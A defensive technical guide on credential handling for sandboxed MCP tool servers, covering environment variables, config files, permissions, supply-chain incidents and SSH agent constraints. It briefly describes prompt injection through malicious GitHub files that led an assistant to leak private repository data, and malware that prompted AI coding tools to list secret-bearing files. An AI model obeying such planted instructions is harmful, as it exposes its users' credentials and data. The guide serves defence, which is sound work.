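# Handling credentials and secrets for sandboxed agent tool servers

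## Tool servers, sandboxes and the credentials they use

A tool server is a program that offers an AI agent functions to call, such as reading a file, querying a database or posting a comment. The agent is a language model running in a loop: the model picks a function, and a program carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model uses to pick its next step. Many of these functions act on outside services that require proof of identity before they respond. The tool server therefore needs a credential, a value or key that proves identity or permission. The confidential part of a credential is the secret. Handling credentials well means giving a tool server enough permission to do its job while limiting what anyone can do if the server, or the agent using it, malfunctions or is compromised.

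Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and gave to the Linux Foundation a year later. Monthly downloads of MCP development kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), though that count presumably includes many automated builds.

### How a host application reaches a tool server

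The host application is the program that runs the agent, such as the desktop assistant Claude Desktop or the coding tool Visual Studio Code. It creates one client for each tool server, a component that manages the connection to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes two standard ways to make this connection.

A local server usually communicates over "stdio" (standard input and output), the text streams that an operating system gives every process. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, the host application starts the server as a child process and writes requests to its standard input, one per line. The server writes its replies to standard output and may write log messages to a separate stream, standard error. To end the session, the host closes the input stream, waits for the server to exit, and kills the process if it doesn't.

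A remote server communicates with its clients over HTTP. The client sends each message as a request to a single address, and one server can handle many clients at once. The error-monitoring company Sentry, for instance, runs an MCP server on its own platform. A developer can also run an HTTP server locally on a laptop, where other programs may be able to reach the network port it listens on.

A tool call takes much the same path over either connection. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces that path. The host forwards the model's request through the client. The server runs the matching code, called a handler, and packs whatever the handler returns into a response. The client passes the response to the host, which adds it to the model's context. A credential is needed only when the handler contacts an outside service, so the model never needs to see it.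 But the protocol doesn't filter the handler's output, so if an error message contains a token, the model receives the token too.

### What a sandbox restricts

Unless restricted, a local tool server runs with the same privileges as the host application, which in practice are the user's. It can read the user's documents, SSH keys and browser data. A sandbox is a container, virtual machine or operating-system restriction that removes some of this access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that host applications launch local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges, and let users grant access to particular folders or networks when a server needs it.

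A sandbox can hide most of the file system from the process inside it, or make a folder read-only. It can limit outgoing connections to an egress allowlist, which lists the network destinations the process may contact. It can also stop the process from inspecting or interfering with other processes. How well a sandbox enforces these restrictions depends on the technology. A container shares the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine, while a virtual machine has its own kernel and so exposes less of the machine to attack.

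A sandbox's restrictions apply only on the machine where it runs. When a tool server sends a valid token to GitHub, GitHub checks the token but has no information about the server's container. A process that cannot change any files on a laptop can still delete a remote repository if its token permits that.

For example, a developer who wants a coding assistant to help with bug reports might install an issue-tracking tool server and run it in a container. Her host application starts the container as a child process and communicates with it over stdio. The container has read-only access to one project folder, and its egress allowlist contains only GitHub's API and one cloud storage endpoint. The server only needs to read and comment on issues in one repository and read one storage folder, where her team keeps the screenshots and log files for the bug reports.

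The container's allowlist restricts which hosts the server can reach, but no container setting limits the server to the one repository or the one folder. Only the credentials can set those limits. If the developer supplies a token that covers every repository she can edit, the server can edit all of them, even though the container's settings are unchanged.

### Kinds of credential

Tool servers use several kinds of credential, which differ in who issues them, how long they last and whether they are bearer tokens. Anyone who has a bearer token can use it without further proof of identity. The entries below describe the usual arrangement, but some services depart from it.

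| Credential | Who issues it | Does it expire? | Is it a bearer token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The service, to an account or project | Usually not, until someone revokes it | Yes |
| Personal access token | The service, at the request of a user, whose permissions it carries in whole or in part | It depends on the service and the user's choice; GitHub allows tokens with no end date | Yes |
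| OAuth access token | An authorization server, typically after a user signs in and consents | Usually, often within an hour or so | Usually |
| OAuth refresh token | The same authorization server, which later exchanges it for new access tokens | Later than the access token, or only on revocation | Often; some clients must also prove their own identity to redeem it |
| SSH key | Nobody: the user generates a pair of keys and registers the public one with the service | Not by default | No: the private key signs a challenge and stays on the machine |
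| Cloud access key | The cloud provider's identity service | Long-term keys don't; temporary ones do | Not on Amazon's cloud, where the secret signs each request |
| Database connection string | A database administrator, who creates the account and password inside it | Usually not, until someone changes the password | In effect: anyone who has the string and can reach the database can log in |

The last column describes what someone gains by capturing a single request, from a log file for example. A captured bearer token can be used for any further request within its scope, which is the set of resources and actions that a credential permits. A captured SSH signature can't open a new session, and a signed cloud request soon expires. These differences matter less than they may seem to, because an intruder inside the container can copy the SSH private key or the cloud secret itself and sign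 with it as the developer did. A passphrase on the key file, or hardware that never releases the key, makes this harder.

Tool servers commonly rely on long-lived secrets. *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports an analysis of 5,200 open-source MCP servers by the security company Astrix. Astrix found that 88% of the servers require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth, the sign-in standard that issues limited tokens in place of passwords. Yan and colleagues searched the source code of 10,655 servers for sensitive data of every sort and found some in 62.5% of them. Credentials made up 56% of what they found, and contact details 30%.

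Makers of tool servers ask for API keys partly because not every service that people want to connect to a model supports OAuth, according to *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* by the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm saw that even official servers ask for API keys, including those for GitLab and Google Maps.

### Two directions of authentication

A tool server sits between a client and an outside service, and authentication can happen on both sides. The client may have to prove to the tool server that it is allowed to call the server's functions. Separately, the tool server has to prove to the outside service that it is allowed to act there. People often confuse these two checks, partly because both can involve OAuth.

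Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how clients get access to HTTP tool servers. If a client sends a request without a token, the server refuses it and returns directions for finding the right authorization server. The user signs in, and the client receives an access token, which it attaches to every later request. The tool server must check that the authorization server issued the token for that particular tool server, known as the token's audience, and must reject any other token. Authorization is optional in MCP, however, and the rules have changed over time. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

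A stdio server skips this procedure. Under the specification, its developers should instead take credentials "from the environment". These are nearly always credentials for the service behind the server, though the phrase can mislead a reader into thinking that they identify the client. The client doesn't need to identify itself, because the host application started the process and holds the other end of the pipe, and the operating system already prevents others from connecting.

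Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the tool server to call the service with a separate token, issued by the service's own authorization server. The tool server must not forward the token it got from the client. Forwarding, or "token passthrough", would make the audit trail unreliable, because the service's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party. Several services would also accept the same token, so an attacker who broke into one of them could use it at the others.

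Suppose the developer's company moved her issue-tracking server to a shared machine and made it available over HTTP. Her host application would then hold a token for the tool server, and the tool server would hold a separate token for GitHub. Someone who stole the first token could call the server's functions, such as adding a comment, subject to any checks the server applies, while someone who stole the GitHub token could use its full scope directly. The secret behind the server is therefore usually the more valuable one. Requiring clients to sign in with OAuth doesn't protect it, and the server may still use an API key that never expires for the service behind it. It is unclear from Doerrfeld's summary which side of the server the 8.5% refers to.

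The developer's setup uses stdio, so the client presents no token. The only credentials left are her GitHub token and her storage credential, both for services behind the server.

### Four sources of harm

The most obvious danger is a malicious server, written to steal or sabotage but installed for a useful function that it may well perform. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives the example of a startup command that installs a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key to an outside address. A sandbox that hides the home directory stops this attack, but it can't hide the credentials that the user gave the server on purpose, because the server needs them to work. Inspecting the code before installation isn't enough either, because a server can change its behaviour after it passes an audit. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems,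 lists this as a "rug pull".

A server built by an honest developer can do the same damage if one of its dependencies is compromised. Tool servers, like most software, consist largely of other people's libraries, and an attacker who adds malicious code to one of them can run it inside the server, with access to the server's memory, files and network, and therefore its secrets. Shen and colleagues note that MCP has no mandatory check on the integrity of a server's contents, so the protocol won't detect the change.

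In prompt injection, a model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. This can happen even when every program is working as its author intended. The model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. An assistant read one of the files through its GitHub tool, followed the text inside, and used a second tool to extract data from private repositories. They argue that sandbox isolation didn't help because the agent carrying out the attack was itself privileged. The developer's issue tracker is exposed in the same way if her repository is public, because its job includes reading text written by strangers.

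Another process on the same machine can also do harm without touching the tool server's code. Trail of Bits list malware that scans the usual locations for configuration files, other users of a shared computer, and unrelated programs with a flaw that lets an attacker read files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers* adds the user's other tool servers, which can all read a shared configuration file when they run under the same account. If the server listens on a local HTTP port, another process may not need the secret, because it can call the functions directly. A web page may also be able to call them through DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat a local address as part of the attacker's site. The container offers little protection against these threats because they come from programs outside it.

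### Theft and misuse in place

These attackers can copy a credential out of the sandbox so that someone can use it elsewhere, even after the sandbox is gone (credential theft). They can also use the credential for unwanted actions from inside the sandbox, without copying it out (misuse in place).

A malicious server or a compromised dependency can steal a credential or misuse it in place. An injected instruction normally leads to misuse in place, because the agent can only call the available functions. In the developer's case, the agent might post the contents of an internal log file as a public comment. An injected instruction can also lead to theft if it can get a function to return the secret. A neighbouring process can steal the credential by reading a configuration file, or misuse it in place by calling an open port.

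Stopping the container ends any misuse of a credential inside it, although it won't undo what has already happened. A stolen API key, as Doerrfeld notes, keeps working until somebody notices and replaces it. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them, but do very little about an agent that misbehaves while its token is valid. A credential broker, a trusted process outside the sandbox that adds the real secret to approved requests, has a similar limit. The sandboxed code can't copy the secret, but it can still ask for anything the broker approves. A narrow scope helps against both theft and misuse. If the developer's GitHub token covers one repository, a thief or a misled agent can use it to reach only that repository.

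Credential theft may also be easier to detect than misuse in place, because a thief's requests may come from an unfamiliar network address that the service can flag. Misuse in place comes from the usual machine and uses the usual token during ordinary work.

The egress allowlist stops the container from contacting an attacker's computer, but it doesn't rule out theft, because GitHub's API is on the list and anyone can have a GitHub account. A malicious server could carry its author's own GitHub token in its code and use it to post the developer's storage credential to a repository that the author controls. A filter that checks only the destination can't distinguish this traffic from a comment on a bug report.

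## Finding secrets in environment variables, arguments and configuration files

To give the issue-tracking server its GitHub token, the developer usually writes the token, or a reference to it, into a configuration file. Most host applications keep their list of tool servers in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values. Her entry might look like this, leaving out the storage credential and the container's file and network settings:

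```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
      "command": "docker",
      "args": ["run", "--rm", "-i", "--name", "issues",
               "-e", "GITHUB_TOKEN", "example/issue-server"],
      "env": { "GITHUB_TOKEN": "the-real-token" }
    }
  }
}
```

An environment variable is a named value that a process receives when it starts. The host application reads its configuration file and starts the `docker` program with `GITHUB_TOKEN` in its environment. The option `-e GITHUB_TOKEN`, with no value after it, tells `docker` to copy the variable from its own environment. `docker` sends the value to the Docker daemon, the background service that manages containers, and the daemon starts the tool server with the variable set. The token therefore exists in several places by the time the server makes its first request to GitHub.

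| Where the token is | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Configuration file | Any process running under the developer's account; the machine's administrator; other users, if the file and folder permissions allow it; her backup service; anyone with access to the repository, if she commits the file |
| Environment of the `docker` program | Other processes under her account; the administrator |
| Docker daemon's record of the container | Anyone who may give the daemon commands, using `docker inspect`, until Docker removes the container |
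| Environment of the tool server | All code in the server, including its libraries; other processes in the container under the same user; the administrator |
| Processes that the server starts | Each of them, unless the server removes the variable first |

On Linux, the file `/proc/<pid>/environ`, where `<pid>` is the process's number, holds the environment variables that the process started with. Normally only the user running the process and the administrator can open it. If a program deletes a variable after reading it, the variable usually remains in this file.

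Command-line arguments are more exposed than environment variables because, by default, any user on a Linux machine can read them by running `ps`. If the developer had written `-e GITHUB_TOKEN=the-real-token`, her token would have stayed in the process listing for the whole session. Published examples sometimes make this mistake. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* includes a command that passes a database password in a `--dsn` argument, though the database account is read-only.

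### Variables that a server inherits

Unless its code specifies otherwise, a program passes a copy of all its environment variables to every process it starts. Suppose the developer set an Amazon cloud key in her terminal for unrelated work, then started her coding assistant from the same terminal. If the assistant passed on everything, each tool server it ran directly on the laptop would receive the key. The key would be an ambient credential, one that a process can reach because of where it runs, though nobody deliberately gave it to that process.

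The MCP development kits, which many host applications use to start servers, avoid this by default. The Python kit passes on only variables that its developers consider safe to inherit. The TypeScript kit's list for macOS and Linux is `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`, according to a copy of its code in Glama's *Codebase MCP*. The host application then adds the variables in the server's `env` entry.

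A host application can override that default, and its developers may have a practical reason to. fbricon (2025), a contributor to the coding assistant Continue, found that Continue couldn't start some servers because it passed them little more than `PATH`. The proposed fix was to pass every variable, although fbricon noted that adding `HOME` and perhaps a couple of others might be enough.

According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1 makes the company's coding tool, Claude Code, strip Anthropic keys, cloud credentials and anything else it recognizes as a credential from child processes. The setting applies to shell commands, stdio tool servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. This implies that these processes can inherit credentials when the setting is off.

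On Linux the same setting also stops shell commands from reading the host's processes through `/proc`. Anthropic mentions this protection only for shell commands, so a tool server running outside a container may still be able to read Claude Code's key from `/proc`, even though the server's environment no longer contains it.

*Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a more detailed policy, which OpenAI's coding tool Codex applies to the processes it starts. The user chooses whether to begin with all the parent's variables, a minimal set or none. Codex can then drop variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, before it applies the user's own exclusions and additions. This filter would miss `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password. Starting with none and adding what the process needs avoids this problem, but takes some trial and error.

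Docker also filters variables, passing the developer's container only those that its options request and those that the image's author built into the image. The Amazon key would therefore reach the `docker` program on her laptop but not the tool server.

### What a variable reference protects

Teams often commit a configuration file so that everyone gets the same tool servers, and Claude Code's `.mcp.json` exists for this purpose. They can keep the token out of the file by referring to an environment variable instead. If the developer replaces `the-real-token` with `${GITHUB_TOKEN}`, the host application reads that variable from its own environment and substitutes the value when it starts the server.

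This keeps the secret out of the file and out of Git, but the server process still receives the real token, and `docker inspect` still displays it. The host application also has to get the value from somewhere, and developers commonly set it in a shell startup file such as `~/.zshrc`, so the reference may only have moved the plaintext token from one file to another.

Claude Code expands environment variable references in a server's arguments as well as its `env` entry, so a `${DB_PASSWORD}` among the arguments becomes a real password in the process listing. It also accepts a fallback value, as in `${GITHUB_TOKEN:-default}`, and anyone who uses a working token as the fallback commits it with the configuration file. If the variable isn't set and has no fallback, Claude Code shows a warning and passes the text `${GITHUB_TOKEN}` to the server as the token, which GitHub will reject.

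Visual Studio Code's own configuration format has a different syntax and more options. According to its *MCP configuration reference*, `${env:NAME}` reads an environment variable, `envFile` loads a file of them, and `${input:NAME}` prompts the user when the server first starts, then stores the answer securely for later use. The prompt avoids a plaintext file, but the secret still ends up in the server's environment. In a remote session, VS Code resolves variables on the remote machine, so a developer who relies on them needs the token there too.

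### File permissions

A plaintext configuration file is safer if only its owner can read it. In April 2025, Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS had the permissions `-rw-r--r--`, which let the owner read and write the file and everyone else read it. It concluded that any user or process on the machine could read the keys inside.

That conclusion may not hold for other users. To open a file, a user also needs permission to pass through every folder above it. macOS normally blocks other accounts from a person's `Library` folder, which holds this file. The finding matters more for programs running under the owner's account, including malware and unsandboxed tool servers. Tightening the file's permissions doesn't stop these programs, because the owner's account can still read it. Trail of Bits adds that automatic backups may copy the file to cloud storage, where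 the laptop's permissions no longer apply.

A tool server can create such a file itself. Trail of Bits examined a community-written server for the design tool Figma. The server saves the user's token with `fs.writeFileSync`, a standard Node.js function that by default requests mode 0666, which means read and write access for everyone. The last three digits set the permissions for the owner, the file's group and all others, and each 6 is the sum of 4 for reading and 2 for writing.

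The operating system then removes any permission listed in the user's umask, a setting that limits the permissions on new files. A common umask is 022, which removes write access from the group and from others:

| | Owner | Group | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested mode, 0666 | 6 (read, write) | 6 (read, write) | 6 (read, write) |
| Umask, 022 | removes 0 | removes 2 (write) | removes 2 (write) |
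| Resulting mode, 0644 | 6 (read, write) | 4 (read) | 4 (read) |

The Figma token would then be in a file that everyone could read but only its owner could change. With a umask of 077, the file's mode would be 0600, which gives no one else access. With a umask of 000, others could change the file too. Trail of Bits describes an attack that uses this, in which the attacker replaces the victim's token with one for an account the attacker controls, so the victim's later designs go into that account.

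### How often secrets end up in these files

Several companies have tried to measure how tool servers handle credentials. All of them sell security products, which is a reason to look closely at their methods.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) describes how Astrix calculated its percentages. Astrix downloaded the README files from 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. It did not examine the servers' code or how people had installed them. Roughly 30% of the repositories were not real servers, so the percentages may be based on about 3,600 servers instead of the 5,200 in the headline. The sample also favours popular projects, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query and Astrix sorted them by popularity.

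Skverer doubts the finding that 88% of servers require credentials, saying the model probably misjudged this yes-or-no question. The figure appears to combine the servers with static credentials (53%), those with OAuth (8.5%) and another 26.4% whose credentials the model couldn't classify. Skverer's definition of OAuth indicates that the 8.5% are mostly servers that use it to access the service behind them, rather than to sign clients in. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables. The model had trouble distinguishing this from storage in a configuration file, since such files usually set the variables.

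Oliveira and Fiser found a similar pattern in a larger sample. Their study for the security company Trend Micro, *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, analysed the code and documentation of 19,402 servers and found that 48% recommend a `.env` file, a plain-text list of environment variables.

GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that it found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub. It confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, were valid. Some of the rest may also be valid, because nobody can automatically test a password for a private system or a token in an unknown format.

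Hush Security studied about 82,000 public configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*. It found a hardcoded secret in 12% of credential slots, the places in a file where a credential belongs. The researchers recognized secrets by their format or randomness and didn't try to log in with any. More than half of the secrets (55%) had no format that identified the provider, so a scanner that looks only for known formats would miss them.

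Hush also checked up to seven earlier versions of 7,681 files that contained credentials. In 243 of those files, about 3%, someone had removed a secret from the current version but left it in Git's history. Anyone who can copy the repository can still retrieve the secret.

These percentages measure different things. Astrix's 53% is a share of servers, based on what their instructions ask for, and a careful user of one of those servers may still store the key safely. GitGuardian's 8.8% is a share of secrets that had already leaked, so it doesn't indicate how many configuration files are free of secrets. Hush's 12% is a share of slots, and Hush counts a slot with a `${VAR}` reference as clean even if the value is in a plaintext file on the user's laptop. The figures therefore don't show that the problem shrank from 53% to 12% between 2025 and 2026.

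GitGuardian and Hush also looked only at public files, while most configuration files are on private machines or in private repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it scanned, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Those figures cover all kinds of code, but they suggest that the public counts understate how often people write secrets into MCP files.

### When a repository decides where a key goes

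An attacker can also obtain a key by changing the address a program sends it to, without reading the file that contains the key. Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point found this flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2026-21852).

Claude Code reads settings from the project's `.claude/settings.json` file, which anyone who can commit to the repository can edit. The file can set environment variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address Claude Code sends its requests to. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) pointed this variable at a program that recorded the traffic. Before they had answered the prompt about whether they trusted the project, Claude Code sent several requests, each containing their full API key. An attacker could therefore publish a useful-looking repository with this setting and collect the key of anyone who opened it in Claude Code.

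GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's advisory, which confirms this sequence. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* gives version 2.0.65 as the first with the fix. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it contacts the network. As Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, the fix protects a user who declines to trust the project, but not necessarily one who accepts without reading the settings. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) listed no known exploitation when the advisory came out in January 2026.

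The flaw has a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, or medium. That may understate the harm, because the score is calculated as if the flaw affected only Claude Code. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that someone with a stolen key could read, replace and delete files in a team's shared workspace on Anthropic's service.

The developer's container wouldn't have helped, because Claude Code is the host application and runs outside it. Her egress allowlist would help against a similar attack on the tool server. If the server read GitHub's address from a variable and a hostile file changed that address, the allowlist would block the connection.

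References to environment variables can also expose secrets. Claude Code expands them in a remote server's address and headers, so a hostile `.mcp.json` could send a token to an attacker's server by including `${GITHUB_TOKEN}` in a header. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a server from this file. Anthropic warns that it loads these servers without asking in non-interactive runs, such as automated builds. Users working with unfamiliar repositories can block this by starting Claude Code with `--strict-mcp-config`, which limits it to servers given on the command line.

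### Whether environment variables are good enough

Environment variables have several advantages. Every programming language and container system supports them, and under the MCP specification, stdio servers should use them for credentials. Each process has its own copy, so two servers can hold different tokens without seeing each other's, provided they run in separate containers or under separate accounts. Variables are also less exposed than command-line arguments. The developer can later replace the real token with a short-lived one or a placeholder without changing the server's code.

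The main weakness of environment variables is that any code in the process can read them. A compromised library can easily find a token, because variable names like `GITHUB_TOKEN` are predictable and one instruction lists every variable. Child processes inherit the token whether they need it or not. Crash reports and debugging output sometimes include the whole environment, and the operating system normally keeps no record of which code read a variable. Anthropic advises against storing API keys in environment variables for Claude Code's cloud sessions, since any command the agent runs can read them.

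Oliveira and Fiser recommend keeping secrets out of the environment whenever possible, but the wrapper script they offer fetches a secret from the OS keychain at start-up and passes it to the server as an environment variable. Astrix's wrapper does the same with a secret from a cloud vault. Both wrappers remove the plaintext file, but they don't change what the running server can read.

A file that only the server's user can read is the usual alternative. It keeps the secret out of `docker inspect`, and child processes don't receive it automatically. But the gain is modest, because malicious code inside the server can read the file as easily as a variable. An environment variable is a reasonable choice for a container that runs one server and holds only the tokens it needs. Removing other copies of those tokens will usually improve security more than changing how they reach the server.

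### An inventory for the issue tracker

A secret may have many copies. In data from a 2025 attack on software developers, GitGuardian counted 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets across 6,943 compromised machines, or about nine per secret. The developer can look for copies of hers with the commands below. She should run them herself, because the output of any command her coding assistant runs will be added to the model's context.

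1. **List the configuration files.** She checks every host application that she has installed, because the same server may appear in several. Claude Code uses `~/.claude.json` and the project's `.mcp.json`, while VS Code uses `.vscode/mcp.json`. Cursor uses `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, and Claude Desktop uses `claude_desktop_config.json`. For each server she notes any credential in the arguments, variables, address or headers, recording its name and location but not its value.

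2. **Trace each reference to its value.** The value may come from a shell startup file, a `.env` file or the host application's own settings. In Claude Code, a variable in a settings file replaces one of the same name from the shell, so the value in her terminal may not be the one that the server receives.

3. **List the running server's variables.** This command prints the names without the values, if the image includes a shell and these standard tools:

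   ```bash
   docker exec issues sh -c "tr '\n\0' ' \n' < /proc/1/environ | cut -d= -f1"
   ```

   Process 1 is the first process in the container, usually the server. She looks up any name that she doesn't recognize.

4. **Check the command lines.** While the server is running, she uses `ps -eo args` on the laptop and looks for tokens and connection strings.

5. **Check the permissions.** `ls -l` shows who can read each file, and `ls -ld` does the same for the folders above it. `chmod 600` limits a file to its owner.

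6. **Search the folder that the container can see.** Read-only access still lets the server read everything in the folder, including hidden files. She checks for `.env` files and for a token inside a repository address in `.git/config`. `git log --all --oneline -- .env .mcp.json` lists commits that changed those two files, and a secret scanner can search the rest of the history.

7. **Check backups and synced folders.** She finds out whether any service copies these files off the laptop, and who can open the copies.

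Suppose she finds four credentials:

| Credential | Where she found it | Who could read it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | `~/.claude.json` and the server's environment | The server; any program under her account; her backup service | Moves it out of the file and replaces it, since the backup has a copy |
| Storage credential | A `.env` file in the project folder, and the server's environment | The server; any other program that can read the folder | Moves the file outside the folder |
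| Old database password | An earlier commit of the same `.env` file | The server, through the `.git` folder; anyone with a copy of the repository | Changes the password at the database |
| Amazon cloud key | The terminal from which she starts the host application | The host application; any server outside a container that inherits all its variables | Starts the host application from a terminal without the key |

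## Removing access to home directories, SSH agents and cloud metadata

So far the developer's container has had access to one project folder. Suppose a new version of the issue-tracking server can also link a bug report to the commit that caused it. To do this, the server uses Git inside the container to download its own copy of the private repository. The download fails because the container has no SSH key.

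The quickest fix is to add `-v /home/dev:/root:ro` to the `docker run` command. This mounts her home directory in the container, so its files appear where programs look for their settings. Git now finds her key in `~/.ssh` and her name in `~/.gitconfig`, and the download works. The same option fixes cloud command-line tools and package managers, which also keep their settings and logins in the home directory, but it gives the server all her other credentials too.

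### What a home directory contains

| Location | What it may hold |
|---|---|
| `~/.ssh` | Private keys, and the names of servers that accept them |
| `~/.aws`, `~/.azure`, `~/.config/gcloud` | Cloud keys and saved sign-in tokens |
| `~/.config/gh` | The token for GitHub's command-line tool |
| `~/.npmrc`, `~/.pypirc` | Package-registry tokens, some of which can publish new versions of her packages |
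| `~/.docker/config.json` | Passwords for image registries, in an easily decoded form |
| `~/.kube/config` | Credentials for Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run containers |
| Browser profile | Saved passwords, and cookies for sites where she is signed in |
| `~/.zsh_history`, `~/.bash_history` | Any secret that she has typed as part of a command |
| `~/.claude.json`, `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | Credentials for her other tool servers |

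Some of these files may hold nothing useful to a thief, because GitHub's command-line tool and Docker can both keep their tokens in the OS keychain, and most browsers encrypt saved passwords. Shell history is easy to overlook, but *Manage credentials*, part of the Docker Sandboxes guide, warns that a secret passed as a command-line option ends up there.

The `:ro` in the developer's option makes the mount read-only. This stops the server from changing or deleting her files, but it can still read and copy her keys. Setting the files' permissions to 600 doesn't help much either, because the server often runs as root inside the container or under the same user ID as the developer, and either lets it read them.

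### What credential-stealing packages collected

In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, on the package registry npm. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440* (2025), a script that ran on installation searched the user's files for credentials and posted them to a new repository under the user's own GitHub account. npm removed the main packages after about four hours. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx, because an editor extension downloaded the latest release to check the version number.

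GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half still worked. The script looked for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH private keys, API keys in environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. It also tried to make AI coding tools on the victims' machines list useful files, which worked on 95 of 366 systems. Some of the tools refused. Two days later, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public.

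The Nx script also added a shutdown command to the victims' shell startup files. A read-only mount would have prevented that change but not the theft. Write access to a home directory is dangerous because the developer's programs, which run outside the container, later read and act on the files there. In August 2026 another attack, on the npm package Keyv and related packages, used configuration files for Claude and VS Code to keep its malware running. GitGuardian reports that this malware searched 469 locations for secrets.

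A larger theft took place in November 2025, when the second campaign of a worm called Shai-Hulud infected 754 npm packages. GitGuardian found about nine copies of each secret in the data from this attack. When the company tested the unique secrets, 3,760 of them (about 11%) still worked, and more than a quarter of those were GitHub tokens.

GitGuardian later classified 59% of the 6,943 machines as automated build systems, so only about 2,800 were developers' workstations. The way the attack worked also partly explains the number of copies per secret. The malware needed a working GitHub token for each upload, included that token in the stolen data, and sometimes reused a token from an earlier victim.

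In March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling different AI models through one interface. They were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and credentials for the three largest clouds. The company warns that MCP servers may have installed the library automatically, as a dependency with no fixed version. It doesn't estimate how many secrets the attacker obtained.

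An egress allowlist would have helped against only some of these attacks. The LiteLLM malware sent its data to a domain that resembled the company's own, which the developer's allowlist would have blocked. The Nx and Shai-Hulud malware sent theirs to GitHub, which her allowlist permits.

Keeping the home directory out of the container helps regardless of where malware sends the data it steals. As far as these reports show, the malware ran directly on the victims' machines and could read everything the user could. In a container without the home directory mounted, it would have been able to read only the server's environment variables, the project folder and the contents of the image.

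### SSH keys and SSH agents

An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a small program that keeps unlocked private keys in memory and lets other programs use them without being able to read them. Those programs connect to it through a socket, a special file for exchanging messages with a running process. They find the socket's path in the variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`.

Suppose Git on the developer's laptop connects to GitHub over SSH:

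1. The `ssh` program and GitHub agree on an identifier for this session.
2. `ssh` sends the SSH agent a login request that contains the identifier, and asks for a signature.
3. The SSH agent signs the request with the private key and returns only the signature.
4. GitHub checks the signature against the public key in the developer's account.

Forwarding an SSH agent to a container makes the agent's socket available inside it. A process there can then use the developer's private key to log in to GitHub, but it can't copy the key. If the developer mounted the key file instead, a thief could copy it and use it from anywhere until the developer removed the public key from every service that accepts it.

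Forwarding an SSH agent prevents theft of the key but still lets an attacker use it, because by default the agent signs for any process that reaches its socket, with any key it holds. In *SSH agent restriction*, Miller (2022) describes the usual attack, in which a user forwards an agent to a machine that an attacker controls, and the attacker uses the keys to log in somewhere else. Miller, an OpenSSH developer, advises people to avoid forwarding where they can.

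The attacker's access normally ends when the container stops, but by then they may have logged in to another server and added a new key there. The egress allowlist is only a partial defence, because an attacker could start a login from another computer and pass just the signature request through the container, as long as that computer and the container can exchange messages.

#### Restricting what an SSH agent will sign

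OpenSSH can restrict a key when the user adds it to the SSH agent. With `ssh-add -c`, the SSH agent asks the user to confirm each use. Miller considers this easy to abuse because the prompt doesn't name the destination server. An attacker can wait until the user is likely to be making connections, when one more prompt seems normal. Hardware keys that require a touch have much the same problem. If a tool server runs Git many times a day, its user would also get used to approving every request.

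With `ssh-add -t 1h`, the SSH agent deletes the key after an hour. This protects the key if someone leaves a container running overnight, but it doesn't stop malicious code that acts immediately.

Destination constraints limit the servers that a key can log in to. OpenSSH introduced them as an experimental feature in version 8.9, and OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent* still describes them in version 10.2. The developer could run:

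```bash
ssh-add -h git@github.com ~/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

`ssh-add` looks up GitHub's host key, which identifies its servers, in her `known_hosts` file and passes that key to the SSH agent. Whenever `ssh` connects to a server, it sends the SSH agent that server's signature on the session identifier. The SSH agent signs a login request only if the request belongs to that session and the server is on her key's list of permitted servers. Code in the container can't pretend that another server is GitHub, because it doesn't have GitHub's private host key.

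Destination constraints have several limits:

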